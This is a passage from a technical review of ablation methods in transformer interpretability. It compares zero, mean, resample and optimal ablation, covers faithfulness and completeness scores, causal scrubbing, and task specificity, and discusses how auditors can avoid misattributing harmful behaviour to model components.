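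The method can also err in the other direction, leaving some loss that is due to inserting the constant. This happens when no constant is neutral, which may be the case if the component normally conveys exact information, because any constant may then convey something specific about the prompt. It also happens when gradient descent fails to find the best constant.

Replacing part of a model's input with an optimal constant can do more damage than adding random noise to it. Li and Janson tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They obscured the subject, here the Eiffel Tower, either by adding random noise to its tokens, as earlier researchers had done, or by replacing those tokens' starting vectors with an optimal constant. The probability of the right answer averaged 30.6% in ordinary runs, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.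 Noise did less damage because it left traces of the subject.

They then restored the ordinary outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time, at the last token, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. When optimal ablation's constant hid the subject, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average. When noise hid the subject, no window recovered more than 20.2%, and the middle windows averaged 7.0%. Optimal ablation therefore gave a sharper contrast between the layers that matter for recall and those that do not.

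### How the substitute changes the circuit

Miller and colleagues show that the disagreements so far need not be errors in measuring a single correct answer. They studied small transformers produced by Tracr, which compiles a written program into a transformer's weights, so the algorithm is known in advance. One of these models, X-Proportion, reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

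Only four parts of this model do anything: the input, one MLP block, one attention head and the output. The program uses the direct connection from the input to the attention head only for the position of each character, which does not vary with the text. Resampling therefore replaces the positional information with an identical copy and the output stays the same, so by that test the connection is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation removes that information, so the connection has to be included.

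The two tests define different tasks, so the weights and prompts can't determine which circuit is correct. Working out where each character stands is part of the task under zero ablation but part of the background under resampling. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) offers the related explanation that such disagreements arise because each substitute creates a different environment for the rest of the model.

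The ambiguity had already led to a wrong conclusion about search methods. Conmy and colleagues had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on X-Proportion and on a second compiled model, which reverses its input, and none fully recovered the expected circuits. Miller and colleagues noticed that the algorithms relied on resampling, or approximations to it, while the expected circuits were the ones needed under zero ablation. After they changed the expected circuits to match resampling and adapted two of the algorithms to test connections instead of whole components, all three algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly.

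### Do newer models show the same disagreement?

According to the formula for the subtracting model, zero and mean ablation should do about the same damage when a component's average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides a test in seven families of models, ablating the 1% of units most involved in judging whether sentences are grammatical. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were around a ten-thousandth or less in the models with high correlations, but often well away from zero in GPT-2.

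GPT-2 may thus be an unusually bad case for zero ablation, although most published comparisons use it. Results for whole heads in a newer model fit this view. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used mean ablation to repeat a set of zero-ablation experiments on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the conclusions held.

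This agreement is limited. The studies compare only zero and mean ablation, which both fix a component at a constant it may never produce, and they remove parts already selected as important. Even in GPT-2 small, different methods can easily agree on the strongest component. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided that model into 24 groups of components, two per layer, and tested them on factual recall. Zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in values from a matched prompt all ranked the first MLP block highest. Agreement on the top component is little evidence of agreement in the middle of the ranking, where an auditor has to decide what to leave out.

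Mueller and colleagues compared optimal ablation with other methods for finding circuits. They estimated the importance of every connection with a gradient, using counterfactual, mean or optimal values as the replacement, and built circuits of many sizes from these estimates. The score is the average distance between the circuits' performance and the full model's, so lower is better.

| Replacement used in the search | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
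|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Random circuit, for comparison | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Counterfactual values did best in all three cases, by a wide margin in GPT-2 small, and optimal ablation had no consistent advantage over the plain mean. But Mueller and colleagues scored every circuit by counterfactual ablation, which they note favours circuits found the same way. They also simplified optimal ablation to save computation: they learned the constants beforehand and then used them in the gradient estimate. In Li and Janson's original method, the constants are learned together with the circuit, so that each constant suits the parts that remain.

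One part of the benchmark avoids the first problem because its score doesn't depend on counterfactual ablation. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit for the name task, then checked how well each search ranked the circuit's connections above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73. The differences are small and come from a single artificial model, but counterfactual ablation did not keep its lead under this score.

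*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) shows the same dependence when comparing search methods. It introduces a learned method for finding the parts of a model that matter for an output, and tests it against existing methods on tasks from this benchmark, first replacing values with those from other prompts and then with zeros. The new method did well in both tests. Several gradient-based methods did well with values from other prompts but much worse with zeros, so a search method's good score under one substitute doesn't guarantee that its circuits will score well under another.

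## Does a circuit still work when the rest of the model is ablated?

Wang and colleagues tested their name circuit in GPT-2 small by keeping its 26 heads and replacing the output of the other 118 with averages. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. They kept each circuit head only at the token positions where they believed it contributed to the task, and ablated it everywhere else. But they left all the MLP blocks running because they reasoned that the task consists of moving information between positions, which only attention heads can do.

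Ablating the rest of the model tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a task. A high score is evidence that the circuit is sufficient under that particular kind of ablation, but other components may also be able to perform the task.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) the average when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. Wang and colleagues count a circuit as faithful if

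|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the name circuit it is 0.46.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. In the max(a, b) model with both inputs at 1, a circuit that contains only a is perfectly faithful, because the output stays at 1 without b. Now remove a as well. The circuit's output drops to 0, while the full model still outputs 1 because it has b. Completeness extends this comparison to every set K of components within the circuit:

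incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit has low incompleteness for every K, so it responds to damage much as the full model does. In the example, K = {a} gives an incompleteness of 1.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues first removed random subsets and then whole groups, such as all the name-movers, from both the circuit and the full model, and the two still performed similarly. They then built the removed set, K, one head at a time, choosing heads to widen the gap between the two. This gap, called incompleteness, reached up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's ordinary logit difference. The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, but that is a coincidence. The sets found by this search mixed heads with different roles, and the researchers did not explain them.

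A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the two heads that suppress the right name, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, so on faithfulness alone it beats the published circuit. Backup heads raise the logit difference and the suppressing heads lower it, so the two omissions probably offset each other. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. But under the head-by-head search, the simpler and published circuits did about equally badly.

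Later studies often use a normalised score. Let m be the average score on the task, and let ∅ stand for the model with every component under study ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Subtracting m(∅), the fully ablated model's score, matters when that model already favours the right answer. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 2, the plain ratio is 75% but the normalised faithfulness is 50%.

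This version of completeness is easier to compute but weaker than the original, because it removes the whole circuit at once. Suppose a model outputs q · max(p, b), where p, q and b are all 1, and the proposed circuit is p and q. Keeping only p and q gives 1, and removing both gives 0, so the circuit scores perfectly on both measures. Removing p alone shows that the circuit is missing b, because the full model still outputs 1 while the circuit outputs 0.

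Researchers also disagree about what a faithfulness above 1 means. Mueller and colleagues point out that some researchers look for the components that help with a task, while others look for every component that affects it, including those that hurt. A circuit without the harmful components may score 1.5, which is a success for the first purpose but as bad as 0.5 for the second. Their benchmark has a separate measure for each purpose. On one, higher faithfulness is better, and on the other, faithfulness closer to 1 is better.

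### How much the 87% depends on the test

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit by ablation:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons and others | Heads |
| What to ablate | Components, connections or whole paths | Components |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled or noise | Mean |
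| Token positions | All, or only some | Only some |
| Direction | Damage an ordinary run, or restore ordinary values in a run on another prompt | Damage an ordinary run |
| Which set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The direction of the test matters even when both versions aim to reproduce the full model's behaviour. If a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, information about the prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. If the researcher instead inserts the circuit's normal outputs for that prompt into a run on another prompt, the information can also travel from the circuit through connections outside it.

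Miller and colleagues retested the name circuit to see how much the other choices matter. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection affects only one of them. When Miller and colleagues ablated all the connections outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. At the token positions specified for the circuit, the median went well above 100%. They find this worrying because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis.

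One possible reason, which they did not test, is how the late heads interact. If the name-movers' output no longer reaches the backup heads or the suppressing heads, the backups are no longer inhibited and the suppressing heads have less to suppress. Both changes would raise the logit difference above its ordinary value.

Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position, including those where the circuit is supposed to operate, also lowered the scores. Computing the mean from fewer prompts lowered them too, and the original test had used only about seven prompts per sentence template.

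The arithmetic matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took a percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher scores. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1:

percentage of the averages = 2 / 2.25 = 89%

average of the percentages = (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%

The second method gives great weight to prompts where the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score for that prompt is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

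Even without the outliers, the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points across prompts. An average near 100% may therefore combine prompts where the circuit overshoots with others where it falls far short. Miller and colleagues conclude that the name circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

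Some of the variation depends on the order of the names. In the store sentence about Mary and John, the correct name, Mary, comes first, an order researchers call ABBA. In the BABA order, John comes first. The name circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for circuits that an automatic search found in GPT-2, each containing 5% of the model's connections. Four circuits, found using different forms of the prompt, all had faithfulness scores 0.32 to 0.45 higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, including one found using only ABBA prompts.

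Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in two other published circuits. One is the circuit that a four-layer model without MLP blocks uses to complete the documentation of Python functions. This circuit's score dropped when they kept it only at the token positions its discoverers had named, which suggests that the model also does important computation at other positions.

The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With resampling, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport and so pushed the model towards a wrong answer. This does not refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to locate where recall happens, but it shows how much the choice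 of replacement can change a score.

### Matching the test to the hypothesis

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, as it did in the compiled model that counts the letter x in a string. Mueller and colleagues give an example from counterfactual ablation. If the matched prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to choose the right name over a random name rather than just produce the right one.

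Some ablation choices follow from how the researcher describes the circuit. A researcher who describes it as a set of connections should ablate connections, and one who names token positions should ablate everything at the other positions. The value that replaces an ablated activation is harder to choose because it depends on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to decide which task they expect the circuit to perform and to describe the whole procedure when they publish a score.

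*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studies subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora, Wu and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and scored it by the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". They ranked MLP neurons by a gradient-based estimate of importance on 300 pairs of sentences. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, set the others to their mean activations, and measured the score on 40 new pairs.

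Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four sentence types. They then looked for the connections between neurons, starting with the top 1,000 neurons, and reached a faithfulness of more than 80% with about 100,000 connections. They acknowledge that even their neuron circuits are still too big for a person to interpret easily.

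The 200-neuron result is impressive for a model of this size, but its scope is narrow. The circuit consists only of MLP neurons, so the ablation sets the other MLP neurons to their mean and leaves the attention heads running. The mean preserves what the sentences share, such as a signal that a verb comes next, and the score compares two forms of the same verb. The neurons therefore explain how the model chooses between singular and plural, with help from attention, but not how it produces a verb at all. The completeness score is measured by removing the whole circuit at once, so it could miss a backup that depends on a neuron in the circuit, like b in q · max(p, b).

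Arora and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment with zero ablation, and their method of choosing neurons still did better than the alternatives. This supports their comparison between methods, but it does not show that the same 200 neurons would score equally well under every ablation.

### Testing the explanation as well as the circuit

The usual sufficiency test leaves the components inside the circuit unchanged. It can support the claim that certain heads are enough, but it cannot test a researcher's explanation of what those heads compute. *Causal scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests both the claim and the explanation by also replacing values inside the circuit.

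Suppose a model receives three numbers, and a researcher proposes that component A detects whether the first number is greater than 3, component B detects whether the second is, and component D combines their outputs to determine whether at least one of the two is. In this explanation, the third number and component C do not matter.

If this is right, A should treat the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) alike, since both begin with a number above 3. The researcher can therefore run the model on the first input and give A the value it has on the second. The value of C can come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements that the explanation permits, choosing the substitutes at random:

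1. Pick an input and start at the model's output.
2. For each component that feeds into the output and matters according to the explanation, pick another input on which the proposed feature has the same value.
3. For the components that supposedly do not matter, pick any input.
4. Repeat the procedure for whatever feeds into each important component, until it reaches the original inputs.
5. Run the model with these mixed values and compare its average performance with the ordinary one.

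Redwood tested explanations of how a small transformer judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The researchers believed that two heads checked whether the string began with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of each kind, and that a third checked whether a bracket ever closed before it had opened. They replaced the activations that each explanation permitted them to replace, then scored the explanation by the share of performance that remained, where 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. An explanation of the three heads' roles and how the first two worked preserved 88%, and one of the roles and how the third worked preserved 84%. The full explanation preserved only 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more replacements and each one can expose a mistake.

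The usual account of how induction heads match the current token with an earlier occurrence did worse under this method. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the simplest version of the account preserved only 35% of performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by revising the account so that the head could match three consecutive tokens instead of one and information could travel by several other routes.

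Causal scrubbing becomes computationally demanding because it follows every path from the output back to the input separately. If an explanation has two important components in every layer, and each reads from both components in the layer before, there are 1,024 paths through ten layers and more than a billion through thirty. The method's developers confirm that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. The method also needs suitable data, which may not exist. For example, testing a claim about texts in which a certain first name occurs at three exact positions requires other texts with that name in the same positions.

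An explanation can score highly and still be wrong. If two features nearly always occur together, the test cannot show which one a component detects. An explanation can also score higher by leaving out the heads that make the right answer less likely, because scrambling their output may improve performance. The test's developers suggest letting a critic add detail to an explanation wherever it would change the score most, so that leaving out such heads brings no advantage.

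A few months after publication, one of the method's developers wrote that they no longer knew how to interpret its percentage scores. A score of 50% might mean that an explanation is mostly right with small gaps, or that it is useless for safety work. The same developer later described the method's main contribution as negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. Others have used the method successfully on small models, including some that do modular arithmetic, so the low scores don't mean that the test is impossible to pass.

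### Ablating the unneeded parts in every combination

Ordinary sufficiency tests remove everything outside the circuit at once. This can hide two parts that cancel each other. Suppose the kept part of a model contributes 3 to the output, and two parts outside the circuit, A and B, contribute +5 and −5:

| Share of A kept | Share of B kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
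| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Removing or weakening either A or B alone changes the output, but ablating them together leaves it at 3, which makes it seem that neither matters. Both matter under a stricter test, which requires the output to stay the same under every combination of full and partial ablations of the parts outside the circuit.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply this standard to a model's weights. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part measures how far its input points in one direction and writes a proportional amount in another. A second neural network then estimates, for every token position, how much the model needs each part. Call this estimate g, where 1 means that the part is essential and 0 that it is not needed. The share of the part that stays in the model during a test is

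share kept = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. An essential part always stays in full, while an unneeded part may stay, disappear or shrink to any fraction. Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts and the estimates together so that the output changes as little as possible whatever the values of r, while as few parts as possible count as needed. Because they shrink weights, they do not have to choose a replacement for a component's output, as in mean or resample ablation.

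They give an extreme example of a decomposition that would pass the ordinary test. For each training text, one could invent a separate part that produces the right output and mark it as needed only for that text. Every text would then get the right output with all the other parts removed, but the invented parts would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. The stricter test leaves some of the other parts switched on, which would usually spoil the output, so it rejects this decomposition.

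Nobody can try every value of r for thousands of parts. Random values take little compute to try but easily miss the worst case. Suppose there are 100 unneeded parts, half contributing +1 to the output and half −1. If each keeps a random share of its contribution, the errors mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 3. An adversary who removes exactly the negative parts moves it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train with both random values and values that an optimiser chooses by gradient ascent to do the most damage.

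The same example shows why complete robustness might be undesirable. Those 100 small contributions could be harmless noise from circuits that are inactive on the current text, and no realistic edit to the model would pick out exactly the negative ones. To keep the optimiser from exploiting such accidents, Bushnaq and colleagues make it use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts. The optimiser is then more likely to need a systematic flaw in the decomposition to do damage across the batch.

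The method was tested on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. The decomposition had about 10,000 parts in active use, of which the model needed 205 on average at each token position. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when the unneeded parts were randomly and partially ablated, and to 2.94 when they were all removed. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The needed parts alone therefore preserve much of the model's ability, but the gap from the original is not small.

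Under adversarial ablation, the result depends on how long the optimiser searches. The damage here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions, measured on 128 texts:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The decomposition holds up reasonably well against a short search for damaging ablations, but a long search can destroy the model's predictions by ablating only parts that the model supposedly did not need. Bushnaq and colleagues say they do not yet know how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging it by the intended use. For example, someone who plans to remove a model's knowledge of biology needs the decomposition to hold up under the ablations that edit might involve, on the texts that matter, and can ignore combinations that only an optimiser would find.

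A comparison of the weight parts with transcoders, which are simpler learned replacements for MLP blocks, shows why the variety of ablations matters. Transcoders can be trained on either the original model's residual stream or the stream as altered by earlier replacements. Those trained on the original stream raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on that stream, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when tested on the altered one. The weight parts raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in either setting, so they were not always the best, but their score depended much less on whether the test matched the training.

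Even perfect robustness would not make a decomposition complete in Wang and colleagues' sense, because the test never removes the parts marked as needed. In max(a, b) with a and b both at 1, one can mark a as needed and b as unneeded, and the output stays at 1 however much b is ablated. This decomposition passes the strictest version of the test, but it does not show that b would keep the output at 1 if a were removed.

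## Does damage after removal show what a component is for?

Suppose a model performs two tasks, A and B, and three of its parts determine the scores:

score on A = s · a

score on B = s · b

When s, a and b are all 1, the scores on tasks A and B are both 1. Removing either s or a drops the score on A to 0, so an auditor who tests only task A cannot tell the two parts apart. Testing task B distinguishes them, because B fails without s but not without a. Ablating everything except s and a would not reveal this difference, since the remaining circuit is perfectly faithful on task A.

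Self-repair can make an important component look useless. An auditor can also make the opposite error, crediting a component with a task because the task fails without it, even though every other task may fail without it too.

### Damage to every task at once

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for parts like s in 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to a short text, ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed, and zeroed more and more of the highest-ranked ones until the model's predictions collapsed. This took between 3 and 45 neurons. Qwen2.5-72B collapsed after three, and then scored zero on all seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions.

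An auditor who tested the same neurons with only one question might wrongly report that they store the capital of France. When asked for that capital, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 without the first of its three critical neurons, 0.46 without the first two and 0.000005 without all three.

Comparing the result with random neurons would have strengthened that mistake. When Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 random neurons, predictions worsened gradually, so the three critical neurons are exceptional. Removing them one at a time would not have revealed the danger either. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing any three of the four critical neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 17.9 to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. An auditor who removes components together to get around self-repair therefore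 runs a greater risk of breaking the whole model.

Random sets are still useful for measuring lost capacity, the harm that comes from removing that much of the model, whichever parts they are. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set from outside it that has the same number of components of each type, since an MLP block is much larger than an attention head:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

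If accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 60% after removing a matched random set of components and 20% after removing the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. The other 20 points of the drop are not evidence about the circuit, because removing the random set causes the same loss. This correction matters most in small models. In late training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 components, removing a matched random set did as much damage on a multiple-choice task as removing one of the task's own circuits.

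Removing one random set of components may do unusually little damage, so an auditor needs to compare the circuit with many sets. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Suppose an auditor wants to claim that removing a circuit does more damage than removing at least 90% of random sets. If the claim is false, the chance that removing the circuit does more damage than removing each of 29 random sets is below 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, which is under the usual 5% threshold. With only three random sets, the chance could be as high as 73%. The difficulty of the test also depends on how the auditor draws the sets, because removing almost any circuit does more damage than removing idle components.

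Shi and colleagues also have a stricter test, which checks whether the model's scores after the removal are statistically independent of the intact model's scores. The name circuit in GPT-2 small fails this test, so some of the ability survives elsewhere in the model. But a model that has lost three critical neurons would presumably pass, because its output no longer depends on much. The test can therefore show that a removal was thorough without showing that it affected only the ability being tested.

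### Credit that belongs to a neighbouring mechanism

Even damage that is fairly specific to a task can lead to the wrong explanation. Researchers had long credited induction heads with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples demonstrate. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

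Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures. But the measures are correlated, and the top induction heads typically scored higher on the function-vector measure than about 90% to 95% of all heads.

When Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated induction heads, accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads, as earlier researchers had found. They then repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage. Most of the damage in the first test therefore came from heads that had both properties.

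The same doubt applies to the collapse of Llama 3 70B after its induction heads were removed, because comparing this with removing random heads cannot show which of two correlated properties mattered.

The older disagreement was partly about what to measure. Some earlier researchers defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

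### Comparing circuits across tasks

Li and Subramani tested specificity on six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, naming the right person, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. They used five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

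They estimated how much each unit mattered on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contains the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks and another from single MLP neurons. They estimated importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the prompt and a matched prompt. RelP uses one modified gradient that treats the attention weights and the normalisation as fixed. They then zero-ablated each task circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

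Their measure of specificity for task A is

specificity gap = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without each other task's circuit

Suppose accuracy on addition falls by 60 points when the addition circuit is removed, and by an average of 58 points when the other five circuits are removed one at a time. The gap is then 2 points. One could instead remove a single circuit and compare the drop on its own task with the average drop on the other five tasks. Averaged over all six tasks, the two methods give the same gap, because both subtract the average of the same thirty cross-task drops from the average of the same six own-task drops.

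They also measured consistency, the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Circuit | Consistency (median) | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
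| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The result in the first row is the most serious for an auditor. These circuits recur from example to example, and removing them does far more damage than removing matched random sets. But performance on each task drops about as much when another task's circuit is removed as when its own is. An auditor who ran only the random control would have named a source for each task and nearly always been wrong.

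The 5.4-point gap in the second row is an average over models with very different results. The gap was about 13 points in each of the Gemma models but between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. Removing these circuits also did little more damage than removing random sets.

The component-level circuits are not specific to individual tasks because they share most of their parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Another, head 15.18, gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the name task. An auditor who studied only the name task might well call this head a name head.

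Removing components that belong to one task's circuit and not another's usually harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception. Removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. A component-level circuit can therefore be specific to its task, but the auditor has to show that it is.

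The discovery method affected the circuits even more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task scored 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56. Two circuits of 20 components each would share about 7 components at the first score and 14 at the second.

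Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Removing a task's neuron circuit harms that task far more than removing another task's circuit does, but only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a typical example belong to the shared circuit. On the name task, though, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani examined this task further in Gemma 2 2B using sparse features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separate network learns to pick out. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the name prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own most important features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, and that those that select the name vary by prompt.

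The search may be working correctly even when specificity is low. Li and Subramani suggest that a model may use the same general operations for many tasks, which might even help it to generalise. In that case the circuits are accurate, but it would be misleading to call one of them "the addition circuit". Some earlier researchers inferred from overlapping circuits that related tasks use the same algorithm, but the circuits for addition and for science questions also overlap, so overlap alone does not show this. All of this evidence comes from models of at most 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers, and larger models may have room for more separate circuits.

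### When a harmful behaviour disappears

This error is easier to make with safety tests, because a model too broken to produce anything useful passes a test for harmful output, even though it would fail a test of arithmetic. Removing the three critical neurons from Qwen2.5-72B would probably stop it from giving instructions of any kind, including dangerous ones.

Imagine an auditor who removes 12 attention heads and finds that a model's rate of harmful instructions falls from 60% to 2%. Before naming these heads as the source, the auditor runs further tests, with these invented results:

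| Test | Intact model | 12 heads removed | 12 random heads removed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives harmful instructions | 60% | 2% | 54% |
| Gives correct harmless instructions | 92% | 11% | 86% |
| Solves arithmetic problems | 88% | 81% | 82% |

Removing random sets of heads from the same layers as the 12 heads does little damage, so lost capacity explains only about 6 of the 58 points. The model can still do arithmetic, so it has not collapsed. But it has also lost nearly all its ability to give harmless instructions, so the 12 heads more likely contribute to writing instructions of any kind. Without the test on harmless instructions, the heads would have looked like the source of the harmful behaviour.

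The most informative comparison is with the task closest to the harmful one, such as prompts of the same form that ask for something innocent. If harmless instructions had stayed near 86%, the case for a specific role would be much stronger. The auditor should still divide the 12 heads into smaller groups, as Yin and Steinhardt did, in case a few heads with another function cause all the damage. Repeating the removal with a different replacement value would also help, because the replacement itself can distort what later layers compute.

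### From the tested prompts to new ones

Even a specific result covers only the prompts that the auditor used. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state which quantity an experiment measures and limit their claims to it. An ablation measures the average change in a score for one kind of intervention over one set of prompts. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, the researcher may claim that the intervention has this effect under the tested conditions. The result does not show that the layer is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards.

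Joshi and colleagues also distinguish an average effect from a claim about a single prompt, for example that the model would have refused this request if a certain head had been off. They say such a claim needs a model of what stays fixed. A researcher can fix nearly everything by rerunning the same prompt, but still has to decide whether to let later components respond to the head's removal.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports, often because of words like "encodes" or "the circuit". Excluding cases that might just be conventional wording lowers the figure to 47%. Language models classified the claims and agreed only moderately with one another.

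Calling a search result "the circuit" for a task is a problem, because a search run on other inputs may return a different circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters a simple copying task, in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and should predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed condition, and ran the search three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

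The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found in only one band's circuit also improved performance in the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits. The search seems to pick one of several interchangeable sets of connections, so a new circuit on new inputs is not evidence of a new mechanism. The method did detect a real difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

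Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on every condition. An auditor can do the same with an ablation and, if the effect varies, weight it by how often each kind of prompt occurs in use:

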